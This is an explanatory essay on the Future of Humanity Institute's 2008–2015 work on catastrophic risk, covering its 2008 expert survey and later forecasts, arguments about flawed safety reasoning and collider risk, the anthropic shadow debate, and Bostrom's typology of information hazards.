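# The Future of Humanity Institute's research on existential and global catastrophic risk, 2008 to 2015

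## The institute, the 2008 conference and its survey of experts

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied large questions about the future of civilization, including which disasters could kill much of humanity or end its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until it closed in 2024. Between 2008 and 2015, its members and their co-authors wrote six short works on how to define, estimate, discuss and rank such disasters: a survey of experts (2008), "Probing the Improbable" and "Anthropic Shadow" (both 2010), "Information Hazards" (2011), "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) and a paper on definitions (2015). The survey is considerably less rigorous than the others.

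A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. An *existential risk* is a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny could therefore qualify as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper he wrote at Yale before FHI existed. "Global catastrophic risk" has a vaguer boundary. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković proposed that a disaster would count if it killed 10 million people or caused 10 trillion dollars in damage. The Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population.

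James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and a major donor to Oxford, paid for FHI's first three years. Bostrom had only three salaried researchers in the early period, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history that one of them, Anders Sandberg, wrote after the institute closed. The researchers spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, for which they had European Union funding. Catastrophic risk was one of four research programmes. Bostrom and Sandberg worked on it, with Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Ćirković as co-authors, and later Owen Cotton-Barratt. By about 2010 the enhancement work was winding down and work on AI was replacing it. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff.

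In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg writes that bureaucracy suffocated it. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough also reports criticism of the institute. He quotes a former member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought FHI kept suffering for being uncooperative, and describes a 2021 resignation letter in which Cotton-Barratt told Bostrom that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The university sent Ough only the statement it had already released, so the faculty's reasons must largely be inferred.

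### The conference of July 2008

From 17 to 20 July 2008, FHI brought specialists in different kinds of disaster to Oxford's Saïd Business School. Astronomers spoke on comets and exploding stars, the virologist John Oxford on the influenza of 1918, Joseph Cirincione on nuclear war, and Peter Taylor on what insurers can and cannot model. There were sessions on climate change, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology (the hypothetical building of machines and materials atom by atom) and artificial intelligence.

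In the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), James Hughes warned that both hopeful and gloomy talk about technology can repeat the patterns of millennial religion, and Steve Rayner compared modern predictions of catastrophe with medieval millenarianism and Melanesian cargo cults. The economist Robin Hanson argued that the severity of wars and earthquakes seems to follow a power law, in which large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Most of the expected harm therefore comes from the few worst events.

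On the first evening, FHI launched *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, with a foreword by the astronomer Martin Rees and contributions from twenty-six experts. Bostrom remarked afterwards that most of the risks in it were human-made. On the last day, Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg presented an early version of *Probing the Improbable*, about the danger that a reassuringly low probability rests on a flawed argument.

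A policy workshop followed on 21 July. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell 2008) includes a recommendation that governments assessing such risks watch for cognitive biases that might skew the results, and that they use prediction markets, structured panels of experts and peer review, none of which FHI had used in its poll at the conference.

### What the participants guessed

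Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, describe an informal questionnaire that went round among the participants. It asked for a best guess at the chance of each type of disaster before 2100, at three levels of severity. These are the medians (half of those who answered gave a higher figure, half a lower one):

| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
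|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
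| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

The columns nest. A disaster that kills everyone also kills a billion, so a consistent respondent's figures can only fall or stay level from left to right, and how fast they fall is informative. For natural pandemics the median drops from 5% at a billion dead to 0.05% at extinction, a factor of a hundred: the participants thought a terrible plague fairly possible and a plague with no survivors almost out of the question. For superintelligent AI it does not drop at all. Taken at face value, 5% and 5% mean that if AI ever kills a billion people it will kill the rest as well. Nuclear war lies in between, with extinction a tenth as likely as a billion deaths. (These ratios are rough. The person with the median answer in one column need not be the person with the median answer in the next.)

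The rows overlap, so adding them up is a mistake. "All wars" includes nuclear wars, and presumably also wars in which someone uses nanotechnology weapons or an engineered virus. Some rows cover every event of a type up to 2100, and others cover only the single biggest. The figure for wars is as high as 98% partly because it covers all wars, including civil wars, over ninety-two years. The extinction column adds up to about 17.6%, close to the 19% in the last row, but this is partly luck, because medians do not add up in general and participants were free to count dangers that the form left out. They named totalitarian world government, climate-induced disasters, resource crunches, asteroids, physics experiments, contamination brought back by space probes, and "other risks".

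Events have tested very few of these estimates. Covid-19 has since killed well over a million people, but one outcome cannot show whether 60% was a good estimate, and scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory.

The form also asked what policymakers should do. Several participants wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to threaten humanity as a whole and harder to launch by accident. Others suggested an international body on catastrophic risk like the UN's climate panel, better defences against the misuse of biotechnology, and refuges. Participants disagreed about AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement. Some would have cut off funding, while others wanted crash programmes to get the technology into the right hands first.

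### How far to trust the numbers

Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking their results "with a grain of salt". The respondents had chosen to spend several days at a conference on global catastrophe, and people who think the subject is overblown mostly don't attend such events. Respondents also guessed about risks outside their own specialties, and the published medians do not separate a virologist's view of pandemics from an astronomer's. The text of the report does not give the number of respondents, although an appendix plots the individual answers as dots.

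Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers when calculating the medians, though they concede that some may have meant "zero" rather than "no opinion". If twenty of thirty respondents gave a figure for a risk and the other ten left it blank because they thought it impossible, the published median would be the median of the twenty figures. Counting the ten blanks as zeros would lower it to roughly the lower quartile of those figures. Leaving out such blanks can therefore only raise the medians or leave them unchanged. The effect is probably largest for the most exotic risks, where a blank is most likely to mean disbelief.

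Sandberg and Bostrom also name biases that may have affected the guesses. One is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. The respondents had been hearing examples for days. Another is unpacking bias, the tendency to give a disaster a higher probability once somebody has listed the separate ways it could happen. They also list optimism and pessimism.

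Nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI, which share first place for extinction in the table, are also among the threats with the least historical precedent. In a more recent objection, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) argues that rankings of uncertain estimates tend to put such threats first, because of an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B one of 1%. If an evaluator estimates A at 2% and B at 1.1%, A tops the list only because its estimate is eight times too high. Underestimated threats fall down the list, and well-studied threats have little chance of being greatly overestimated.

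The blogger titotal simulated an evaluator who ranks a hundred threats, most of them tiny, and whose estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth about two times in three. The evaluator overestimated the top-ranked threat by a median factor of 60,000. titotal stresses that this is a blog post with very uncertain inputs, and that the true factor could be orders of magnitude larger or smaller.

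The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, but its size in the 2008 survey is harder to establish, since the curse grows with the size of the errors and the number of candidates. A group's median should be less erratic than one evaluator's guess to the extent that the members' mistakes are independent, and they may not be very independent among people who read the same books. The form listed only eight kinds of disaster, though someone had picked those eight from a longer list of possibilities. These considerations don't yield a corrected figure, but they do give a reason to be less confident in the two 5% medians than in the 1% for nuclear war.

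### Later estimates

Others have since asked similar questions, some with much more care. Ord published his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range prediction. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarizes the results. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) polls people attending the Summit on Existential Security, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the latest round of a standing panel of AI experts.

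| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | Human extinction before 2100 | 19% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within the next hundred years | about 1 in 6 |
| 80 specialists, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| 89 superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
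| AI experts, May–June 2026 | By 2100, a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, if AI progress is rapid | 15% |

Ord's estimate of one in six gives little support to the survey's 19%, although the numbers are close. His estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including those that leave survivors, and runs about twenty years past 2100. It is also one man's judgment, and hardly an independent one, since Ord belonged to FHI and had co-written a paper for the 2008 conference.

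The tournament allows the most direct comparison because the event and the deadline are the same. Its specialists' estimate was about a third of the 2008 figure, and its superforecasters' was about a twentieth. For AI alone, the specialists' estimate was much closer to the 2008 figure, at 3% compared with 5%, while the superforecasters' was 0.4%. Molecular nanotechnology, which tied for first in 2008, is not among the organizers' list of main subjects. Its absence might be an example of the optimizer's curse, or it might only reflect a change in fashion.

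The tournament has weaknesses of its own. The organizers gave participants seven earlier forecasts of AI risk to read, four of which were exactly 5%, so the specialists may have stayed close to that number. Track records don't settle which group to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 shorter-range questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found that specialists and superforecasters had done about equally well. Even if one group had done better, skill at three-year questions may not carry over to 2100. The forecasts also predate the release of ChatGPT, but a Lancet commission on threats to health still relied on the AI figures in October 2026, according to Anderson (2026) in *Is The World Ending?*

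The February 2026 summit poll is the closest to the 2008 survey in its sample, since both polled people at a gathering who already worried about existential risk. Answers in 2026 ranged from 5% to 95%. However, the 2026 question was broader, which matters because one respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely. Commenters also complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, and had then circulated memos arguing for some of those ideas. An organizer replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos.

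*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some indication of how much self-selection can affect an audience's estimates. Before a talk at Harvard, the median listener put the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at around 50%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered a very similar question in 2023, the median was 5%. Self-selection may not explain the whole tenfold gap, because the wording, answer format and date also differed somewhat. Nobody put the 2008 questions to a comparison group, so there is no way to tell how much self-selection affected the 19% figure.

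The mid-2026 expert panel considered a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population, not extinction. That is a little over 800 million people today, so the panel's 15% is best compared with the 2008 estimates for a billion deaths. For a catastrophe of that size caused by AI by 2100, the panel's median estimate was 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The Oxford participants, who were not offered separate scenarios, had estimated 5%.

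## Estimating risks when the argument or the record may mislead

The participants in the Oxford survey were guessing, but for some dangers, such as asteroid impacts and accidents at particle colliders, scientists can calculate a probability, which is often reassuringly small. Two of FHI's papers give reasons to doubt such results. *Probing the Improbable* covers mistakes in the reasoning behind a calculation, and *Anthropic Shadow* covers disasters that are missing from the historical record because they would have left nobody to find the traces.

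### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Hillerbrand and colleagues point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, and the catastrophe could happen in either case, so the full probability has two parts:

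P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X given A, which is one in a billion in the report. P(not A) is the probability that the argument fails, and P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if it does. For illustration, Hillerbrand and colleagues set both of these at one in a thousand, so their product is one in a million. The other term in the formula adds only about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A report that calls a disaster impossible has the same problem, because it sets P(X|A) at zero but doesn't change the risk from a failed argument.

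The correction matters only for very small probabilities. Adding one in a million to a 10% chance of disaster makes no practical difference. The correction also almost always raises the estimate. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a hidden mistake could mean that the true risk is lower, but it can be lower by at most one in a billion, while it could be higher by far more.

To estimate how often arguments fail, Hillerbrand and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hillerbrand and colleagues treat this estimate as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted.

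"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible faults in an argument into failures of theory, model and calculation. Its example of a theory failure is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He worked from the planet's heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces more of it. The example of a model failure is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The designers understood the relevant physics and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew. The example of a calculation failure is the Mars probe NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

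An argument is sound only if its theory and model are adequate and its calculation is correct. The probability that all three conditions hold is P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C), where T, M and C stand for the conditions in that order. The model's probability is conditional on the theory being adequate because a model built on a bad theory is likely to be bad too.

### The collider calculation

Hillerbrand and colleagues applied this to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Critics had feared that collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A third fear was vacuum decay, in which a collision tips space into a lower-energy state that spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The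 usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions, many far more energetic, for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the stars.

One influential analysis used an argument of around 30 steps to put the strangelet risk at Brookhaven below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

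Hillerbrand and colleagues calculated how unlikely an LHC disaster would have to be for the expected loss to be tolerable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must stay below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, then the probability of disaster given that it fails, P(X|not A), must be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

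Additional arguments can reduce the chance of error. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and their failures are independent, both fail only once in a million. Hillerbrand and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis of black holes by Giddings and Mangano for combining arguments in this way. Giddings and Mangano first argue that any black hole would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, stable black holes should still keep their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. If that is wrong too, then either a black hole would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The arguments share authors and much of their physics, so their failures are probably not fully independent, and the chance that all of them fail is higher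 than multiplying the separate chances would give.

### The number that nobody has

The weak point in all this is P(X|not A). Nothing in the method says what it should be, and the answer depends on it almost entirely. This is what happens to the one-in-a-billion report, with the chance of argument failure held at one in a thousand:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Revised probability of catastrophe |
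|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Choosing 50% out of ignorance doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. *What Are the Odds?* (2025), a paper on existential risk from AI, contains an example. Someone with no idea whether a safeguard would work gives it a 50% chance. They then split that 50% equally between two ways it could work, notice that one is impossible in this case, and lower the figure to 25%.

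The two unknowns are also hard to combine because both depend on what counts as argument failure. If any slip counts, failures are common, but most don't overturn the conclusion, so P(X|not A) should be low. Counting only mistakes that destroy the case for safety makes failures rarer, but P(X|not A) may then be much higher. Retractions and arithmetic slips are evidence about faults in general, so it is risky to estimate the frequency of argument failure from them and then estimate P(X|not A) as though every failure were serious.

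Hillerbrand and colleagues discuss the objection that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it could, so the world seems just as likely to end if you hold on to the pencil, and the expected losses cancel. This is reasonable, but it means that background knowledge can settle the matter without a formal proof of safety. A physicist could argue similarly about strangelets, which are dangerous only if several speculative hypotheses are all true. Colliders lie somewhere between the pencil and a known hazard, and the method provides no way to determine where.

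The other objection is that their own paper might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and one should take safety reports at face value. The remaining 10% chance that it is right still raises a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million. But this calculation assumes that the method, if correct, gives a risk of one in a million, which depends on choosing one in a thousand for P(X|not A). If P(X|not A) were one in a million instead, there would be hardly any correction.

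The remaining demand is that anyone who relies on a tiny probability should also say what would happen if the argument for it failed, and give reasons. This seems the right standard for any safety report, but it falls well short of showing that the LHC was too dangerous to switch on.

*Anthropic Shadow* challenges the common-sense reasoning that surviving a possible hazard is some evidence that it is safe. By that reasoning, the Earth's survival since the LHC began operating in late 2009 is evidence that the collider is safe, as is its survival through billions of years of cosmic rays before then.

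### Disasters that leave no witnesses

If each of a thousand planets like Earth has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given period, about 500 will have one. If the inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption, somebody survives on about 50 of those planets. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves about 550 where anyone can examine the geological record. Only 50 of those records, or about 9%, show an eruption.

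Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, derive the general formula from Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let P be the prior probability of a catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it. Assume also that we would certainly exist if it had not happened. The probability that it happened, given that we exist, is then

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

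The numerator is the chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors, and the denominator is the overall chance of survivors. With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the result is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, so the prior is 5.5 times higher. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already named the ratio of the prior to the result the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from history.

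The "anthropic shadow" is the region of possible history that nobody could observe. For example, an asteroid 100 kilometres across cannot have struck Earth in the last million years, because humans would not be here to study the crater. Ćirković and colleagues expect this effect to lower estimates for hazards that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors, that remain uncertain, and whose frequency scientists infer mainly from traces on Earth. The hazards they list are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts, and extreme solar flares.

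Evidence from beyond the Earth reduces the bias. Astronomers can count stellar explosions in other galaxies, and knowledge of the Sun's neighbourhood makes a collision with a black hole look unlikely without relying on the Earth's past. The Moon keeps its craters better than the Earth does, but scientists cannot date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago. Supervolcanoes are the paper's best example. The eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago may, according to the paper, have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people.

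Most human-made risks have no long historical record that could be distorted, but physics disasters are an exception. Hut and Rees argued in 1983 that colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays. Nobody would survive vacuum decay (Q = 0), so the paper argues that our survival shows nothing about how often it occurs. It also criticizes the LHC safety study for repeating the mistake by appealing to the age of the solar system.

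### A correction with its own mistake

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had tried to get round the problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If catastrophes were frequent, they reasoned, most civilizations would appear early in cosmic history, before their part of space was destroyed. Because the Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, they inferred with 99.9% confidence that sterilizing catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. Taking natural collisions to be at least a thousand times as likely as colliders to trigger such a catastrophe, they put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

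In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent found a basic error in their argument. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so the date of formation is not evidence about the rate. The argument works only for catastrophes that would also have prevented the planet from forming. Kent added that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report supported a ratio of only ten rather than a thousand.

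Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent and others for spotting loopholes and revised the paper. The later version uses the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay, where it is relevant. For strangelets and black holes, it relies on the planets and old stars that have visibly survived. It keeps the factor of a thousand. Hillerbrand and colleagues present the 2005 paper as the repair of a flawed safety argument. They warn that the repair could also be flawed, which was true of its first version.

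### Thomas's rebuttal

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there was no bias to correct. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence, because long survival is more likely where eruptions are rare. Taking this into account lowers the estimate by exactly as much as correcting for the bias would raise it.

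The proof is short. Suppose the record covers n periods and contains k eruptions, none of them fatal. If the chance of an eruption in each period is P, the probability of getting this record is

[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

Everything before the last factor is the ordinary formula for k heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The last factor, Q^k, is the chance that life survived all k eruptions. Because it does not contain P, it reduces the likelihood of every possible eruption rate by the same proportion and does not change how the rates compare. The best-supported rate is still the observed frequency, k/n.

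The cancellation is easier to see in an example where Q is still 0.1 and the record shows one eruption in eleven periods. Taken at face value, the record gives a true rate of one in eleven, while the 5.5-fold correction would raise it to one in two.

| What happened | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
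| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 39% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.05% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The anthropic shadow, in the middle row, is a real but limited effect, and Thomas argues that it is a mistake to consider it alone. Even when Q is zero, a long history without the event is like a long run of coin tosses that all land tails. The coin's chance of heads is probably above zero, but it is probably small.

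Thomas makes the same criticism of *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which reasons from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million; at one in 87,000 it would be about 10%. The paper concludes that the risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. It also tests models that allow for the possibility that observers might need a long evolutionary past to exist. Thomas thinks this was unnecessary, which leaves the paper's simple bound intact. Even at one in 14,000 a year, natural causes would account for less than one percentage point of the 19% chance of extinction by 2100 in the Oxford survey.

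### Whether existing is evidence

The disagreement is about whether to include the top row of the table. If we must take our existence for granted before we start reasoning, we exclude that row, and the table favors the higher eruption rate. This assumption rests on the idea that nobody could observe their own absence. Ćirković and colleagues don't defend the assumption at length, but their conclusion needs something like it.

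Thomas replies by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on a Mars where no eruption can kill anybody. Jill studies the Earth's history and learns that life there has survived with few eruptions. She can use this to estimate the eruption rate, since she would have been alive to observe it if eruptions had ended life there. Jack knows the same facts. He also knows that he is Jack, but that seems irrelevant to how often volcanoes erupt. So the fact that he couldn't have observed a fatal eruption doesn't weaken his evidence.

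This relies on a view about chance that Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute. Under some theories, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your world. This makes worlds with fewer people more probable, because you are more likely to be any particular person in a small population. It leads to the "doomsday argument", the argument that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think.

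Rose (2024) opened a forum discussion with *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a post with the same title as Thomas's paper. Participants tested whether such theories could support the anthropic shadow. In one example, the risk of extinction per period is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After one safe period, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. Lukas Finnveden showed that with two inhabited planets, the random-pick theory lowers it only to 38.5%. Another commenter, Trammell, attributed this small difference to the doomsday argument. To get a full anthropic shadow, in which survival is no evidence about the risk and the probability stays at 50%, you would have to compare yourself only with observers at the same stage of history. Trammell did not think anyone held that view.

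In the same discussion, Will Howard objected that survivors might still make worse decisions, but he withdrew the objection after simulating a game he had proposed as an example. A player draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. Eventually the player must choose between another draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. Everyone who reaches the choice has seen no red balls, whatever is in the jar, so their evidence seemed misleading. However, more players survive to face the choice when red balls are rare, and this makes up for the selection. Ordinary updating gave the best strategy in the cases Howard tried, though he had not proved that no counterexample exists.

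Alexey Turchin still thinks survival hides some of the danger, though he estimates that in most plausible cases this effect shortens the Earth's habitable future by only one or two orders of magnitude, leaving millions of years. The underlying philosophy is also unsettled. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), a paper on quantum mechanics, depends on treating the existence of life as something that needs explaining, and so rejects the view that we must simply take it for granted. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes the choice of which observers to compare ourselves with as a continuing obstacle to learning about life elsewhere. Neither paper gives a reason to drop the top row of the table, and without one Thomas's argument is stronger.

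If survival counts as evidence, Hut and Rees were entitled to use it in the collider debate, as was the LHC safety study. Taking the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang at face value, Thomas calculates an average wait of at least 4.5 billion years for vacuum decay. By the same standard, Tegmark and Bostrom got at least 2.5 billion, so the uncorrected argument gives the stronger assurance. Hillerbrand and colleagues had cited the argument's supposed flaw as proof that experts can overlook a serious mistake in a safety report, but if the argument is sound, this example doesn't support their point.

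## How true information can cause harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This excludes the danger of people believing something false, such as a mistaken safety report. Bostrom's 2009 draft of the paper contains the same definition.

The definition leaves out lies and mistakes. It also leaves out commands, because a dictator who orders an invasion does harm by giving the order rather than by revealing a fact. Justified harm doesn't count either. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, that is an information hazard only from the criminal's point of view. The category is still very broad, and includes both the genome of a lethal virus and the ending of a film.

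Bostrom set out to catalogue harms. He did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so calling something an information hazard doesn't imply that anyone should suppress it.

### How dangerous information spreads

Bostrom distinguishes six "modes" in which information can pass from one person to another. The 1918 influenza virus, whose genome is public, can illustrate several of them. The sequence is a *data hazard* because it is specific information that someone might use to recreate the virus. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that can be dangerous even without such detail. Knowing that a laboratory can build a virus from its sequence might be enough to prompt a capable team to try, just as the first nuclear explosion showed every government that a bomb was possible.

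An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to ideas or data that are already public. A would-be attacker has a vast literature to search, and most of the possibilities in it would fail. If a panel of experts announces that its country is least prepared for one particular virus, the announcement greatly narrows the attacker's search, even though it contains no new facts about the virus.

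There is some historical evidence that true information can cause harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organization RAND, reports instead that al-Qaeda's deputy leader began the programme after studying Western biomedical publications and copied methods from journals. Both accounts may be true, but they suggest different remedies, since withholding laboratory methods would not have stopped officials from discussing their fears in public. The programme never carried out a large-scale attack, so it is better evidence that information can start such an effort than that it can make one succeed.

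Trying to keep information secret can draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. He concedes that research on existential risk might do more harm than good by pointing out new dangers, though he likes to believe that it doesn't.

The other three modes have less to do with weapons. A *template hazard* works through imitation, as when a rival copies a firm's organization or a child copies a bad role model. A *signaling hazard* comes from what a message or action reveals about the sender. For example, able scholars may avoid an important subject that attracts cranks because they fear for their own reputations. An *evocation hazard* comes from the presentation, since a vivid description can trigger states of mind that a dry account of the same event would not.

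### Six kinds of harm

Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects. The clearest cases involve adversaries, who become more dangerous when they learn something useful. A country can therefore endanger itself through its own research. Suppose it leads the world in weapons, but its secrets leak, so it can't stay more than about one generation ahead of its rivals. Each new generation it develops lets its rivals advance too, so its lead stays the same while everyone's weapons become more destructive. Bostrom suggests that a country with far superior conventional weapons might do better not to rush to develop a fission bomb.

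Information can also damage social organization and markets without helping any enemy. In one of Bostrom's examples, hundreds of drivers on their way to a music festival reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a hunch that is correct two times in three. The first two turn right. The third has a hunch that the festival is to the left, but two hunches outweigh one, so he turns right too, and so does everyone behind him. Bostrom puts the chance that the whole crowd gets lost at one in nine, the chance that the first two drivers are both wrong. This seems too low, because two such drivers agree only five times in nine, so once the first two have agreed, the chance that they are wrong is one in five. If thick fog had hidden the cars ahead, about two-thirds of the drivers would have gone the correct way.

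Some harms depend on irrationality or error. In a well-known experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the number of countries in Africa. Those who saw a higher number gave higher estimates, although they could see that the wheel was irrelevant. Participants in the 2022 tournament were given forecasts of AI risk to read, which may have had a similar effect.

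Information can also directly harm valuable states of mind. In an example Bostrom discusses, a dying mother has a son who has been killed at war. She will die in peace unless the letter with the news arrives in time, in which case she will spend her last days in despair. Bostrom does not conclude that she is better off not knowing, because on some theories of well-being, knowing the truth about what matters most to a person is part of a good life, even when it is painful.

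Information systems are another kind of hazard. They can malfunction or suffer cyberattacks, but they can also do harm while working as their designers intended. For example, a trustworthy government might build a database on its citizens and use it well, but a later government might search it for opponents.

Development hazards arise when progress in a field creates dangerous capabilities, regardless of who is competing at the time. Physicists who worked on quantum theory out of curiosity laid the foundations for the bombs that killed perhaps 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Useful advances can also pose such hazards, and Bostrom stresses that this alone is no reason to stop them.

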